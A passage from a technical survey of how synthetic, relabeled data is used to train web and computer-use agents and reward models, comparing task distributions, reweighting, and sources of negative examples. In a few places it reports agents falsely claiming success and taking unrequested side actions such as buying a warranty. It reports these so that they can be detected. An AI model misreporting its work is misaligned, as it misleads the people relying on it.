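On the flight-booking page of MiniWoB++, every BAGEL demonstration booked a flight in December, while the test dates were spread more evenly over the year. An exploring agent has no target date, so it may accept the month that the calendar shows first. If so, the demonstrations never show how to move to another month.

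On a toy search engine, the demonstrations included tasks such as searching for cars and opening the second result. In the test, the agent had to open the ninth result, which requires knowing how many results each page holds and moving to the right page. BAGEL raised the test score by only five points.

The third mismatch was in SciRex, the part of ToolQA with questions about scientific papers. A typical BAGEL question was about approaches to computing graph similarity, and its answer named three families of methods, whereas the test questions required specific numbers from particular papers. No model, with or without demonstrations, answered any SciRex question correctly, so the mismatch explains why BAGEL's data didn't help rather than why the questions were hard.

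General questions are easy to write in hindsight, because almost any passage on a topic answers a general question about it. The difficulty correction in Eysenbach and colleagues' formula would make such goals less likely to be chosen, but BAGEL's labeler has no such correction.

Another BAGEL experiment suggests that irrelevant demonstrations can be worse than none. On ToolQA, adding demonstrations chosen at random rather than by similarity to the question lowered the agent's F1 score from 40.9 to 38.0. These demonstrations were in the agent's prompt, where a bad example can mislead it directly, so the harm may be smaller in fine-tuning.

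Instruction-first data can have the same problem. Murty and colleagues suspect that starting from proposed instructions did worse on MiniWoB++ because the instructions the model tended to propose didn't match the benchmark's. They suggest giving the pipeline a little information about the target instructions. A few real requests might be enough, although in PAE, showing the task proposer screenshots from human demonstrations added only about one point.

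### Instructions that describe the run

*SynWeaver* objects that tasks rewritten to fit a run read like procedures. It bases this on the design of other pipelines, since its own experiments measure success rates and diversity, not how natural the instructions sound. The wording probably does matter, because a procedure already contains the plan. If the instruction says to search, sort and open the first product, the agent only has to turn each step into a click, whereas a user who types "cheapest blue mug pls" leaves the agent to work out the steps.

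NNetNav's published examples show other traces of the run. One instruction for the shop's admin panel is to add a hoodie and a television to the catalog "and then start the process of adding a new customer". A user is unlikely to ask for a process to be started but not finished, so the run probably ended at that point. Another instruction asks the agent to set a forum profile to German and the time zone of Accra, and then to look at search results for an art forum. In a third, the labeler asks for "a kitchen utensil organizer within a certain budget" without giving an amount.

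Murty and colleagues list these among a few dozen examples. Many of the others sound natural, such as a request for cycling directions from Brooklyn to Manhattan. The list shows that odd instructions occur, but not how often.

Users also often state a rule and leave the agent to find the items that meet it. *The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents* (Yang, Yonack and colleagues, 2025), a study of the search company Perplexity's browser agent, gives the example "unsubscribe me from all promotional emails that I receive more than twice per month". Suppose an exploring agent unsubscribes from three shops' emails. A labeler would probably write "Unsubscribe from the emails of these three shops", because the clicks don't reveal any rule about frequency. The label is accurate, but an agent trained on it gets no practice at counting emails and deciding which senders qualify. Similarly, NNetNav's instruction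 to mark a particular exercise ball as in stock names the item that the agent happened to find.

A labeler can include a selection rule in the relabeled goal when the agent's actions reveal it. For example, if the agent sorted mugs by price from low to high and chose the first one, the labeler can reasonably describe the goal as choosing the cheapest mug. This works only when the exploring agent acts as if it were following a rule, which is one reason to give it a persona.

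### OS-Genesis against human instructions

The best evidence for synthetic instructions comes from Sun and colleagues, who compared OS-Genesis data with human data for phones. The table shows the average length of the instructions and of the tasks. GPT-4o wrote the "proposed" tasks from a first screen, then wrote the "imitated" tasks in the style of the proposed ones.

| Source of instructions | Words, phone tasks | Steps, phone tasks | Words, web tasks | Steps, web tasks |
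|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed | 9.64 | 5.64 | 11.79 | 8.74 |
| Imitated | 9.84 | 3.43 | 8.45 | 7.37 |
| OS-Genesis | 18.01 | 5.60 | 19.68 | 4.46 |
| Human | 18.71 | 5.31 | no figure | no figure |

On phones, OS-Genesis instructions are nearly as long as human ones and lead to tasks of about the same length. On websites, they use about 4.4 words per step, compared with 1.3 for proposed tasks, so they may spell out more of each task, but there is no human figure for websites for comparison.

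Sun and colleagues also tested how useful the instructions were as training data. They took 500 human-written tasks from AndroidControl that matched the apps in AndroidWorld, had GPT-4o carry them out, and trained InternVL2-8B and Qwen2-VL-7B on the runs. The same models did better after training on an equal amount of OS-Genesis data. In a second comparison, agents trained on OS-Genesis data reached more than 80% of the average success rate of agents trained on 1,000 trajectories that people had recorded.

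The first result doesn't necessarily show that synthetic goals are as good as human ones. One of Sun and colleagues' explanations for it is that tasks written in advance sometimes didn't fit the state of the software. For example, "Delete the 7 a.m. alarm" is impossible on an emulated phone with no alarms. OS-Genesis tasks are more likely to be possible because they start from something the program found on that phone. The experiment therefore favors tasks that suit the test environment, whether or not they resemble users' requests.

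Their other explanation is that GPT-4o may have misread what the human writers meant. Deployed agents will have the same difficulty with users' requests. When the same model writes the instructions and carries them out, it rarely misreads them, which makes the data cleaner but less like real use.

The second result is a better test of usefulness because the human data includes both instructions and competent runs. But it measures the instructions and trajectories together, so the loss of up to 20% could come from either. The people in both comparisons were also writing or recording tasks for a dataset, so their instructions may differ from those of a user who wants to delete an alarm.

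### What word counts and diversity scores measure

Similar length is weak evidence of similar content. "Put the cheapest blue mug in the cart" and "Open the returns policy and read the second paragraph" are about equally long but ask for different things. Length also depends on the prompt, and the OS-Genesis prompt asks for details such as file names and times. The average length of the human-written tasks may itself be too high. Anupam, Brown and colleagues (2025) argue in *BrowserArena* that open-web benchmarks describe tasks in highly specific terms that users are unlikely to choose. If annotators write more precisely than users do, a labeler that matches their length probably writes too precisely as well.

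Papers on synthetic data also report diversity, in several forms:

- Sun and colleagues turned each instruction into a vector with a language model and averaged the cosine distance between pairs, which is larger when the sentences differ more in meaning. OS-Genesis had the largest average distance of the synthetic sets.
- *SynWeaver* used NovelSum, a score that combines differences in meaning with how crowded each region of meaning is. It scored 0.3805, and SynthAgent, the next best, scored 0.3725. On cosine distance the two were practically tied, at 0.5820 and 0.5825.
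- For NNetNav, GPT-4o sorted each site's instructions into intents, such as finding holiday recipes. It found 25 intents per live site on average, with a perplexity of 16.2. Perplexity here is a statistic, unrelated to the company. It gives the number of equally common intents that would be as evenly spread as the real ones.

With q(c) for the share of instructions that have intent c, the perplexity is

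$$\exp\Big(-\sum_c q(c)\,\log q(c)\Big)$$

This formula uses only the synthetic shares, so it doesn't measure how closely the tasks match users' requests. Suppose a labeler's instructions for the mug shop are split equally between searching for mugs, sorting them, comparing two of them and reading the returns policy, while customers' requests are split equally between tracking a parcel, returning a mug, paying for an order and changing an address. Both sets have a perplexity of 4, although they have no task in common. Average cosine distance has the same flaw, since two sets can be equally spread out but cover different tasks. *SynWeaver* used 1,009 human-written tasks from Mind2Web as the reference set for NovelSum, but a higher score still means more variety, not a closer resemblance to those tasks.

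A measure of match has to include the users' shares p(c). A simple one adds up the smaller of the two shares for every intent:

$$\text{overlap}=\sum_c \min\big(p(c),\,q(c)\big)$$

The overlap is 1 for identical mixes and 0 in the mug-shop example. Computing it requires a sample of real requests, and none of these diversity scores uses one.

More diversity can even mean a worse match. Sun and colleagues found that people's instructions were varied but their actions were not, probably because people stick to familiar ways of doing things. OS-Genesis runs were more varied, which may teach an agent more about the software but also makes the runs less like a person's.

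### Missing details and unstated conditions

Relabeled data is least likely to resemble real use when a request leaves something out. A labeler can write a vague instruction, such as "Put a mug in the cart", but the run then counts as a success whichever mug the agent chose, so the agent learns that any mug will do. An exploration run also has no user, so it can't show the agent asking which size the user wants. Some pipelines deliberately remove vague requests. SynthAgent, for example, treats a missing detail as a fault in the task and has a model fill it in.

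Conditions that users leave unstated are even harder to handle. If an exploring agent accepts a $30 delivery charge on its way to the checkout page, the labeler has no reason to object, because nobody was going to pay. The resulting instruction accurately describes the run, but the demonstration teaches the agent to accept the charge.

*BrowserArena* gives some evidence of how much these conditions matter to people. Anupam and colleagues recruited paid participants in five English-speaking countries, who each described a task and then watched two agents attempt it on live websites. The participants chose the better run and marked steps that fell short of their expectations. Their judgments capture preferences that are hard to write into an instruction, such as whether the agent's steps were reasonable. The final set has 109 tasks from 98 people.

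For 25 of the tasks, other people then judged the same two runs. Their majority vote agreed with the original participant in 63.2% of cases, and most of the disagreement was about whether to call a tie. Once Anupam and colleagues excluded ties, the majority always agreed with the participant. Outsiders could therefore usually tell which run the task's writer would prefer, which suggests that hidden conditions rarely determined the writer's preference.

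This result is mildly encouraging for synthetic data, but the test was small and the stakes were low. Participants wrote their tasks for a survey, and the new judges spent an average of 57 seconds on each task. Someone paying for a delivery with their own money might care about details that neither group noticed.

### What people ask a browser agent to do

*BrowserArena* can't show which tasks are common because Anupam and colleagues told participants to submit tasks that involve clicking through websites and to avoid questions that a search page or a chatbot could answer. Yang and colleagues' study is more useful here. It covers Comet, Perplexity's browser with a built-in agent, from July 9 to October 22, 2025. They drew a random sample of 100,000 people who had used the agent and sorted all their requests to it into topics and tasks.

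The table sets their results beside the 15 live websites in NNetNav's data, sorted roughly by topic.

| Topic | Share of Comet requests | NNetNav's live sites on the topic |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity | 36% | GitHub |
| Learning and research | 21% | arXiv, Cambridge Dictionary, Coursera, Hugging Face, Wolfram Alpha |
| Media and entertainment | 16% | BBC News, ESPN |
| Shopping | 10% | Amazon, Apple |
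| Travel, careers and everything else | about 17% | Booking, Google Flights, Google Maps, Allrecipes, Google Search |

Only one of NNetNav's 15 live sites serves the topic that Comet's users asked about most. NNetNav took its list of live sites from WebVoyager, so its mix reflects that benchmark. Common intents in the live-site data included holiday recipes, cooking for children and the prices of Apple products. The number of sites on a topic doesn't show how many demonstrations cover it, and NNetNav's WebArena half adds a code-hosting site and a shop's admin panel, which people also use for work. But no site in either half is an obvious fit for document editing, which made up 8% of Comet requests.

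The five most common tasks were help with exercises (9%), summarizing research (7%), creating and editing documents (7%), searching for products (6%) and searching for research (6%). The top ten of 90 tasks accounted for 55% of requests. Relabeled data probably resembles user requests most closely in searching and filtering, which exploring agents do all the time.

Yang and colleagues also found that the five most-used sites handled 97% of requests about videos and 97% of those about music, but only 28% of account-management requests and 35% of those about shopping for services. A developer who explored only five sites could therefore cover most video requests but would miss nearly three quarters of account-management requests.

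This mix is itself a biased sample. Comet's early adopters made many more requests than later users, and people in digital technology jobs accounted for 30% of the total. People also ask an agent only for what they think it can do, so a task the 2025 agent did badly would be rare in the logs even if many people wanted it. Requests also shifted over time from travel and media toward productivity, learning and careers.

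Newer evidence doesn't settle this question for browser agents. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026) analyzes the use of Codex, a coding and work agent that OpenAI originally designed for software development. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) cites a finding that programming accounts for 58% of the tokens that developers' agents use through OpenRouter, a model marketplace. It also warns that existing studies mostly cover US-based platforms and may not represent use elsewhere.

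### Tasks that caution leaves out

Some of the gap between the synthetic and real mixes is deliberate. To avoid disrupting live sites, Murty and colleagues banned logins and submissions and ran at most ten agents at a time, with a half-second pause between actions. They prompted the agents to stop at buttons such as "Sign up" and "Sign in". They acknowledge that the ban on logins limits which tasks the data can contain, and Explorer's data has the same limitation.

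The rules are sensible, since an exploring agent that places orders and sends messages would cost money and bother real people. But they exclude much of what users want. Four of Comet's most common categories, which together make up about 35% of requests, usually involve a signed-in account: courses (13%), document editing (8%), account management (7%), and social media and messaging (7%). Some of these requests, such as reading public posts, don't need an account, but the total also leaves out email, calendars, banking and every purchase.

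NNetNav's prompt created another gap by fixing the dates. It told agents on Booking and Google Flights to choose January 1 to January 3, 2025, so any trip in that data that followed the prompt covers the same three days, an even narrower range than BAGEL's December flights.

The benchmark scores don't show either problem. According to Anupam and colleagues, WebVoyager leaves out sites that require a login, and its tasks were partly adapted from Mind2Web and partly generated by a language model. Murty and colleagues, like PAE's team, left out the Booking and Google Flights tasks. An agent can therefore score well on WebVoyager without signing in to a site or choosing a date.

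Self-hosted sites avoid the restrictions. On WebArena, NNetNav's agents logged in, and their demonstrations include posting on forums, creating projects and managing orders. Practice there carries over to live sites to some extent. The agent trained only on WebArena data scored 28.1% on WebVoyager, far above the untrained model and about seven points below the agent trained on live sites. WebVoyager doesn't test skills such as posting and managing orders, so it is unknown whether those carry over.

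### Reweighting to the users' mix

If a developer knows what users ask for, the obvious correction is to train more often on the tasks that users want and less often on the others. Each demonstration of type c gets the weight

$$w(c)=\frac{p(c)}{q(c)}$$

where p is the users' share and q the synthetic share. Suppose 1,000 demonstrations from the mug shop have the following mix:

| Task | Synthetic share | Users' share | Weight | Share after reweighting |
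|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find or compare products | 70% | 30% | 0.43 | 37.5% |
| Put a product in the cart | 25% | 30% | 1.2 | 37.5% |
| Look up delivery or returns rules | 5% | 20% | 4 | 25% |
| Pay for an order | 0% | 20% | undefined | 0% |

The weights correct the proportions among the first three tasks. They do nothing for the fourth, which has no examples to weight. Its 20% share is spread over the other tasks, and the agent still never sees a payment page.

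Reweighting can also hide the gap from the developer. Suppose the trained agent completes 60% of the product searches, 50% of the cart tasks, 30% of the lookups and none of the payments. Its average success rate on the synthetic mix is 56%. Reweighting lowers this estimate to 49% and appears to correct it, but the agent would complete only 39% of users' tasks.

The weights also have drawbacks even where they work. Each of the 50 demonstrations of looking up rules now counts four times, so the agent sees the same few pages repeatedly, and a label error among them does four times the damage. The effective sample size, commonly estimated as the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of their squares, falls from 1,000 demonstrations to about 497.

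Whether a task counts as missing depends on how finely the developer divides the categories. BAGEL's data contains flight bookings, so a developer can easily calculate a weight for "book a flight", but applying it only produces more December flights. Dividing the category by month would show that eleven of the twelve months have no examples. Usage studies report broad categories such as product search, so a developer who relies on them may match the published mix and still miss most of the tasks people want within those categories.

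The missing tasks need new demonstrations. For the mug shop, a developer could build a test copy with a working checkout and let agents explore it, or have people record a few real purchases.

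## Can a reward be learned from relabeled successes alone?

Even if relabeled goals matched users' requests exactly, the relabeled data would still contain only successes. An agent can learn from these by copying the actions, but a reward also has to recognize failures.

Let s(g, τ) be the score that a model gives trajectory τ under goal g, and let σ turn that score into a probability of success. Training on relabeled pairs alone minimizes the average of −log σ(s(g, τ)). A model can push this loss toward zero by giving every trajectory a high score, whatever the goal.

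Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from good behavior, but it still needs other runs for comparison. In Eysenbach and colleagues' formula, the log probability of a demonstration depends on its return minus log Z, where Z is the sum of the exponentiated returns of all possible runs. Raising every score equally also raises Z, so the fit improves only if the demonstrated run's score rises relative to the others. Nobody can add up all possible runs on a website, so a developer has to sample some of the others, which again means finding failures.

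### Where the failures can come from

Take the white-mug run after a labeler has given it the goal "Put a white stoneware mug in the cart." A developer has four ways to get failed examples from data like this:

| Source | Example | What it teaches |
|---|---|---|
| Mismatched pair | The white-mug run with "Find cycling directions to Manhattan" | The goal and the run should concern the same thing |
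| Original goal | The white-mug run with "Put the cheapest blue mug in the cart" | The result must meet the condition the agent missed |
| Rejected episode | A run that opens and closes two menus, with the labeler's best guess | Aimless runs deserve low scores |
| Deliberate near miss | The white-mug run with "Put a white travel mug in the cart" | The detail that somebody changed matters |

A program can make mismatched pairs simply by shuffling the goals, but these pairs are too easy to reject. Suppose the data has 10,000 goals, of which 20 ask for a mug in another color. A random goal is one of those 20 only once in 500 draws, so a model that checks only the topic correctly rejects about 99.8% of the mismatched pairs, yet it would accept the white mug when the goal asks for a blue one. Drawing goals from the same shop makes the pairs harder, but it also mislabels more successes as failures.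 For example, "Search for mugs" may come from a different run, but the white-mug run fulfils it too.

The original goal is a much better negative example, because the agent tried to achieve it and fell short. The original and relabeled goals share the same trajectory, so the reward model has to read the goal and can't succeed by noticing that failed runs are longer or end on an error page. AgentHER already uses such pairs in preference training, but to train an agent rather than a reward.

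However, the wording of a goal can reveal whether it is labeled a success. In AgentHER, a language model wrote all the successful goals and people wrote the failed ones for WebArena, so a reward trained on these pairs could learn to treat the model's style as a sign of success. AgentHER's prompt also tells the labeler not to reuse the original request, which tends to make the two goals less alike and easier to distinguish. Adding successful runs with human-written goals and failed runs with model-written goals would remove the shortcut based on style. Runs that began as free exploration have no original goal to use as the failed example.

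Some rejected episodes are more useful than others for training a reward. NNetNav mostly prunes runs that no sensible goal fits, and a reward needs little training to reject a run that did nothing. A much more useful example comes from BAGEL, whose filter sometimes rejects a run with a white mug that the labeler called blue. In both cases, the failure label is only as reliable as the judge. *Reward Prediction with Factorized World States* (2026) generates simpler failures with random actions and filters them to reduce the risk of labeling an accidental success as a failure. However, random runs rarely resemble an agent's plausible mistakes.

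Deliberately including near misses supplies those mistakes. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026) introduces a benchmark for reward models and aims for failures that a model can't reject by length or formatting. Some are real mistakes by different models. Others come from rules that drop a condition, swap one item for another or introduce a budget error. The rest are high-scoring runs with small edits to the agent's text, while the recorded tool calls and their outputs stay unchanged.

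What a model learns from near misses depends on how the developer makes them. *Position* (2026), a robotics paper that argues for training rewards on bad behavior, describes methods that shuffle or perturb successful runs. One of them, ReWind, trains a model to predict t/T at step t of a real run with T steps, and zero at every step of an altered one. In the mug shop, a model trained this way would learn that the cart shouldn't appear before the search results. But the white-mug run visits pages in a normal order, so this training would give the model no reason to lower its score.

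### What a contrastive reward learns

Mismatched pairs are the easiest negatives to produce, and training on them has a mathematical solution that shows what the resulting score means. Let p(g | τ) be the probability that the labeler writes goal g for trajectory τ, and let p(g) be that goal's share of the pool. For each trajectory, the model sees K goals, one written by the labeler for that trajectory and the others drawn at random from the pool, and has to pick the labeler's goal.

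Given the list, the probability that goal i is the labeler's is

$$P(i\mid \tau, g_1,\dots,g_K)=\frac{p(g_i\mid\tau)\prod_{j\ne i}p(g_j)}{\sum_k p(g_k\mid\tau)\prod_{j\ne k}p(g_j)}=\frac{p(g_i\mid\tau)/p(g_i)}{\sum_k p(g_k\mid\tau)/p(g_k)}$$

The last step divides the top and bottom by the product of all the p(g_j). The model turns its scores into probabilities in the same form, as exp s(g_i, τ) divided by the sum of exp s(g_k, τ). Its loss is lowest when the two agree for every list, so the best score is

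$$s^*(g,\tau)=\log p(g\mid\tau)-\log p(g)+c(\tau)$$

The term c(τ) can be anything, because adding the same number to every goal's score for one run doesn't change which goal the model picks.

Nothing in this derivation asks whether the run fulfils the goal. Suppose a run in a clothes shop puts a blue shirt in the cart, and the labeler describes such runs in two ways:

| Goal | How often the labeler writes it for this run | Share of all goals | Ratio | Score, with c(τ) = 0 |
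|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Add the blue shirt to the cart" | 70% | 1% | 70 | 4.25 |
| "Browse shirts" | 30% | 10% | 3 | 1.10 |

The run fulfils both goals, so a reward for success should be the same for both. The contrastive score instead measures how much this run raises the chance that the labeler would use each goal's wording.

This is partly desirable, because subtracting log p(g) lowers the scores of vague goals that fit almost any run, much like the difficulty correction in inverse reinforcement learning. If a labeler inferred goals exactly as Eysenbach and colleagues' formula prescribes, the score would equal the return minus log Z, plus a term for the trajectory. But a real labeler follows its prompt and its own naming habits, and the learned reward reflects those.

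Developers mostly use a reward to compare several runs of the same instruction, and the scores aren't comparable if the free term c(τ) differs between runs. One fix is to show the model one pair at a time, half of them matching and half random, and ask whether the pair matches. The best score is then the same formula with c(τ) equal to zero.

For a given goal, this version ranks runs by how often the labeler would give them that goal. Suppose another agent reads the size guide before adding the blue shirt. The labeler usually describes this run as "Check the size guide and add the blue shirt to the cart", and writes the shorter goal only 10% of the time. Under the shorter goal, this run scores log(0.10/0.01), or 2.30, compared with 4.25 for the direct run, although both carts hold the same shirt.

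Users may also phrase goals in ways the labeler never does, such as "get me that blue tee." For such a goal, both p(g | τ) and p(g) are zero, so the formula is undefined. The model never sees the goal in training, either as a match or as a mismatch, so its score is an extrapolation. A pretrained language model may well recognize the paraphrase, or it may take the unfamiliar wording as a sign that the goal doesn't belong to the run. Rewriting the goals in many styles, in both matched and mismatched pairs, would narrow this gap as far as the rewriting model can imitate users.

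If each pair of goal and run has a correct success or failure label, the best score is the log odds of success given the goal and the run. The labeler's habits in naming goals then don't affect the score for any goal and run that the data covers. Failed examples with reliable labels are therefore more useful than the same number of shuffled pairs.

### ARMAP: relabeled goals and altered actions

No published reward model for web or computer use appears to have learned from relabeled successes alone. The closest is ARMAP. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ARMAP*, built their training data mainly with the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1:

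1. The model reads a page and proposes an instruction.
2. An agent attempts it.
3. The model reads the finished run and rewrites the instruction to fit what happened.
4. It then changes some of the actions and carries them out, which produces a run that should fail the rewritten instruction.
5. A small vision-language model, VILA-3B, learns to score the original run above the altered one.

The altered runs are near misses. In one WebShop example, the instruction asks for two speaker units with a certain impedance and power for under $50. In the altered run, the agent clicks on a different product and writes that it meets the requirements. A reward has to check the product to reject this run. But an altered run can succeed by accident, for instance if the other product also meets the request.

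The WebShop reward was trained on 2,436 such pairs. Chen and colleagues used it to choose among runs, so the evidence for its accuracy is indirect. With Llama 70B as the agent, a single run scored 50.4 out of 100 on average. Using the reward to pick the best of up to ten runs raised the score to 62.0, and using it to guide a tree search raised it to 66.8. On ScienceWorld, a text game about school experiments, picking the best run barely helped the same agent (57.3 against 57.2), although it helped weaker agents.

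The type of loss mattered a great deal. Chen and colleagues also trained the reward to label each run separately as a success or a failure. With this reward, Llama 70B scored 47.2 on ScienceWorld, ten points below a single run without any reward. This is probably because comparing two runs under one goal cancels anything that depends only on the goal, such as how common it is or how the labeler phrased it. Labeling runs separately requires scores that are comparable across goals.

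ARMAP shows that relabeled goals can help train a useful reward if the training data also includes failures. Its experiments don't show how much of the benefit comes from the relabeling, because every version tested includes the altered runs.

### ExeVRM: wrong instructions for good runs

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Video-Based Reward Modeling for Computer-Use Agents*, kept the runs and changed the instructions. Most of their successful runs came from public datasets of desktop and phone use. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 read part of a successful run and wrote an instruction that made sense on the same screens but that the run didn't fulfil. It also explained the mismatch and identified the step where the mismatch first appeared. People then checked the pairs and kept the good ones.

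The training set of about 53,000 examples also includes 23,000 real agent runs on OSWorld, 32% of which the benchmark's scripts marked as successful. The resulting model, ExeVRM, receives only the instruction and one screenshot per step, so an agent's claims about its own success can't influence it. The table shows accuracy on held-out examples, including that of ByteDance's Seed-2.0 Pro, the strongest commercial judge.

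| Judge | Real agent runs, Ubuntu | Human runs, Ubuntu | Mac and Windows | Android | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, untrained | 71.4% | 69.0% | 66.5% | 64.5% | 67.7% |
| ExeVRM 8B | 82.5% | 84.0% | 89.0% | 83.5% | 84.7% |
| Seed-2.0 Pro | 85.1% | 77.2% | 81.0% | 78.0% | 80.3% |

ExeVRM beats Seed-2.0 Pro in the three columns where the failures come mainly from GPT-5.2's instructions, the same procedure that produced ExeVRM's training data. It does slightly worse on the real agent runs, by about five out of 190, and those 190 runs cover only ten tasks.

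The contrastive formula suggests why the synthetic columns may overstate ExeVRM's ability. When one author writes the matching goals and another writes the mismatched ones, the best score is the log ratio of how likely each author is to write that goal for that run. ExeVRM could then reject many pairs just by recognizing GPT-5.2's phrasing. Song and colleagues could test this by having GPT-5.2 rewrite the matching instructions too. Some of what ExeVRM learned clearly carries over to real failures, since it gained 11 points on them, but its training data also included thousands of real failures.

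### OS-Shepherd: real failures at scale

*OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), which shares several team members with OS-Genesis, relied on real failures. Agents from five model families carried out instructions on websites, desktops and phones, and the team deliberately collected extra failures. Several strong judges graded each run, and the team kept only the runs on which nearly all of them agreed. The resulting dataset has 96,600 examples, some of them from public datasets.

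About 25% of the Ubuntu and Windows instructions and about 10% of the web ones came from reverse task synthesis. For learning a reward, this method has an advantage over relabeling because an agent attempts each synthesized task in a new run, which can fail.

After fine-tuning on these examples, the team used reinforcement learning on runs that look finished but aren't. The table gives results on 1,019 human-labeled runs and on 284 hard ones, about 70% of which are failures.

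| Judge | Accuracy | Successes accepted | Failures caught | Accuracy, hard runs | Failures caught, hard runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, untrained | 76.7% | 98.9% | 59.9% | 39.4% | 14.1% |
| OS-Shepherd-9B | 86.1% | 86.6% | 86.0% | 60.2% | 57.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.7% | 91.1% | 88.9% | 69.7% | 69.7% |

The untrained model already accepts nearly every success and misses 40% of the failures. Training it on successes alone would reinforce its main fault, which is accepting failed runs. OS-Shepherd accepts 12 percentage points fewer of the successes but catches 26 points more of the failures. On the hard runs, a judge that rejected everything would match Opus 4.8's accuracy, so the share of failures caught is informative only alongside the share of successes accepted, which was 66.3% for OS-Shepherd and 69.8% for Opus.

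A version with 35 billion parameters, about four times as many, performed similarly, reaching 85.6% on all runs and 62.7% on the hard ones. This suggests that the data matters more than the size of the model. The smaller version is also cheap enough to use as a reward throughout training. Sun and colleagues estimate that a modest round of reinforcement learning needs 51,200 verdicts, which would cost about $68 with OS-Shepherd-9B and $4,000 with Opus 4.8.

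A reward model trained on synthetic data can also measure something other than success. *Automating SKILL.md Generation for Computer-Using Agents via Interaction Trajectory Mining* (2026) trains a reward model on synthetic preferences between plans, without any judgments of whether a completed task succeeded. The model learns how closely a plan resembles an annotated one.

### Scoring single steps

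Relabeled successes can supply their own negative examples only for step-level rewards, because a successful run can include unnecessary steps. For example, an agent may open an irrelevant menu in a run that ends with the right mug. Hindsight Supervised Learning marks irrelevant actions, and these marks could be used to train a reward that identifies unnecessary steps. They could not teach it to identify mistakes that make a run fail, because every relabeled run succeeds at its new goal.

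Published step-level models have taken their examples of failure from other sources. Song and colleagues list Web-Shepherd and GUI-Shepherd, both from 2025, among the models that score individual steps, and say that GUI-Shepherd relies on experts to annotate failures. Their own procedure gets a similar signal without experts by having GPT-5.2 identify the step at which a run departs from the wrong instruction.

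Developers could use OSReward's human-labeled runs to test all these sources directly. They could fine-tune copies of one model on the same relabeled successes, adding shuffled goals for one copy, original goals for another and near misses for a third, then compare how many of the hard failures each copy catches.

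## What errors the labeling model makes and how they reach the reward

A reward model can learn from shuffled goals, original goals or near misses only if most of the labels are right. In a pipeline without human annotators, language models write the goals and decide which pairs to accept, so their mistakes end up in the reward model's training data.

### Five kinds of mistake

Some labels and verdicts contain claims that the pages don't support. For *AgentRewardBench*, Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) had experts label 1,302 runs by web agents, then looked at where a GPT-4o judge went wrong. In one run, the agent failed to filter a list by a unique ID but wrote that it had succeeded, and the judge repeated the claim. A labeling model can also make up a claim itself, for example when it guesses the final answer of an NNetNav run. If the last page lists both a walking and a driving route,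 the model may copy the wrong distance into the training data.

Judges also accept partial work as complete. A user in the same study asked an agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a character on the box. The agent put the cereal in the cart and stopped, but the judge wrote that the agent had purchased it. NNetNav's judge makes this mistake partly by design. A task more than 70% done can earn a 4 out of 5, and according to Lù and colleagues, the original implementation accepts a 4. A run that completes eight of an order's ten steps could therefore enter the data as a completed order.

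A labeler can also assign the wrong purpose to a run. NNetNav's labeling prompt states that an agent carried out a user's instruction and asks the model to guess that instruction. The exploring agent had a persona but no instruction, so the prompt pushes the model to find a purpose even when there wasn't one. Suppose an agent in the mug shop opens the returns policy and then the page for a mug on sale. The labeler might write "Find out whether the sale mug can be returned." The agent visited both pages the instruction requires, but it never looked for the rule on sale items.

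Side effects are easy to miss because an instruction can describe a run correctly without mentioning them. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that buys a warranty when the user wanted only the product. In the mug shop, an agent might tick a newsletter box on its way to the cart. "Put a white mug in the cart" still describes the run correctly, so the label isn't strictly wrong, but an agent trained on this pair learns to tick the box. Judges are bad at finding such actions. When Lù and colleagues asked a GPT-4o mini judge to flag side effects, only about 7% of the runs it flagged had any.

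The last kind of mistake happens after the judge has accepted a pair, when a language model rewrites NNetNav's recorded actions to fit the new instruction. The next page in the record still shows the site's response to the old action. Suppose the labeler wrongly describes the white-mug run as buying a blue mug. On the product page, the model replaces the exploring agent's click on "Add to cart" with a click on the blue option. That step by itself is a better training example than the original. But the next recorded page is a cart with a white mug in it, and the model has to write an action for that page too. If it writes that the task is done, the agent learns that a white mug satisfies a request for a blue one. The judge can't catch this, because it grades summaries of what the old actions changed.

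The same problem can occur when the label is correct. If the exploring agent reached the mugs through the category menu and the model replaces that step with a search for "white mug", the record contains a search followed by a category page.

### When the labeler and the judge make the same mistake

A judge removes a label error only if it notices what the labeler missed. NNetNav makes this less likely by using one model, Llama 3.1 70B, for every component when building its main dataset. If the model tends to assume that the product in the cart matches the search term, it will probably do so as both labeler and judge. The two also read the same summaries instead of the pages, so a wrong summary misleads both.

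Suppose a labeler writes instructions for 1,000 runs and gets 800 of them right. Two judges each accept 90% of the correct instructions. One accepts 30% of the incorrect ones, while the other, which misses the same kinds of errors as the labeler, accepts 80%.

| | Judge with its own mistakes | Judge that shares the labeler's mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Right pairs accepted, of 800 | 720 | 720 |
| Wrong pairs accepted, of 200 | 60 | 160 |
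| Share of accepted pairs that are wrong | 7.7% | 18.2% |

The judge that shares the labeler's mistakes discards 80 right pairs to remove 40 wrong ones, and the error rate falls only from 20% to 18.2%. In general, if e is the share of wrong pairs before filtering, f the share of wrong pairs that the judge accepts and r the share of right pairs that it accepts, the odds of an error in the accepted data are

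$$\frac{e}{1-e}\cdot\frac{f}{r}$$

If the filter accepts wrong labels as often as correct ones (f = r), it doesn't make the remaining labels more accurate, however many it rejects. For relabeled data, f has to be measured on the labeler's own mistakes. Researchers usually measure how often a judge accepts an agent's failure at an instruction written beforehand, which is easier. A labeler's mistake is an instruction that the labeler already thought fit the run, so a judge will probably accept it more often than an ordinary failure.

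*ANCHOR* (2026), a pipeline that generates data for agents that use graphical interfaces, comes closest to measuring the result directly. Its verifier checks whether the final state of the screen satisfies a summarized task description. Annotators reviewed 100 runs that the verifier had accepted and agreed with it on 87. The 95% confidence interval for the share of wrong pairs is about 8% to 21%, too wide to show whether the verifier behaves more like the first judge in the example or the second. *ANCHOR* describes most of the 13 disagreements as minor, borderline cases.

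### What wrong labels cost an agent

BAGEL reports two measurements that seem to disagree. In the first, on MiniWoB++, removing wrong pairs by hand added seven points, about half as much as the demonstrations had.

The second was on ToolQA, where they gave the agent the usual retrieved demonstrations but shuffled the instructions among them.

| Demonstrations in the prompt | ToolQA score (F1) |
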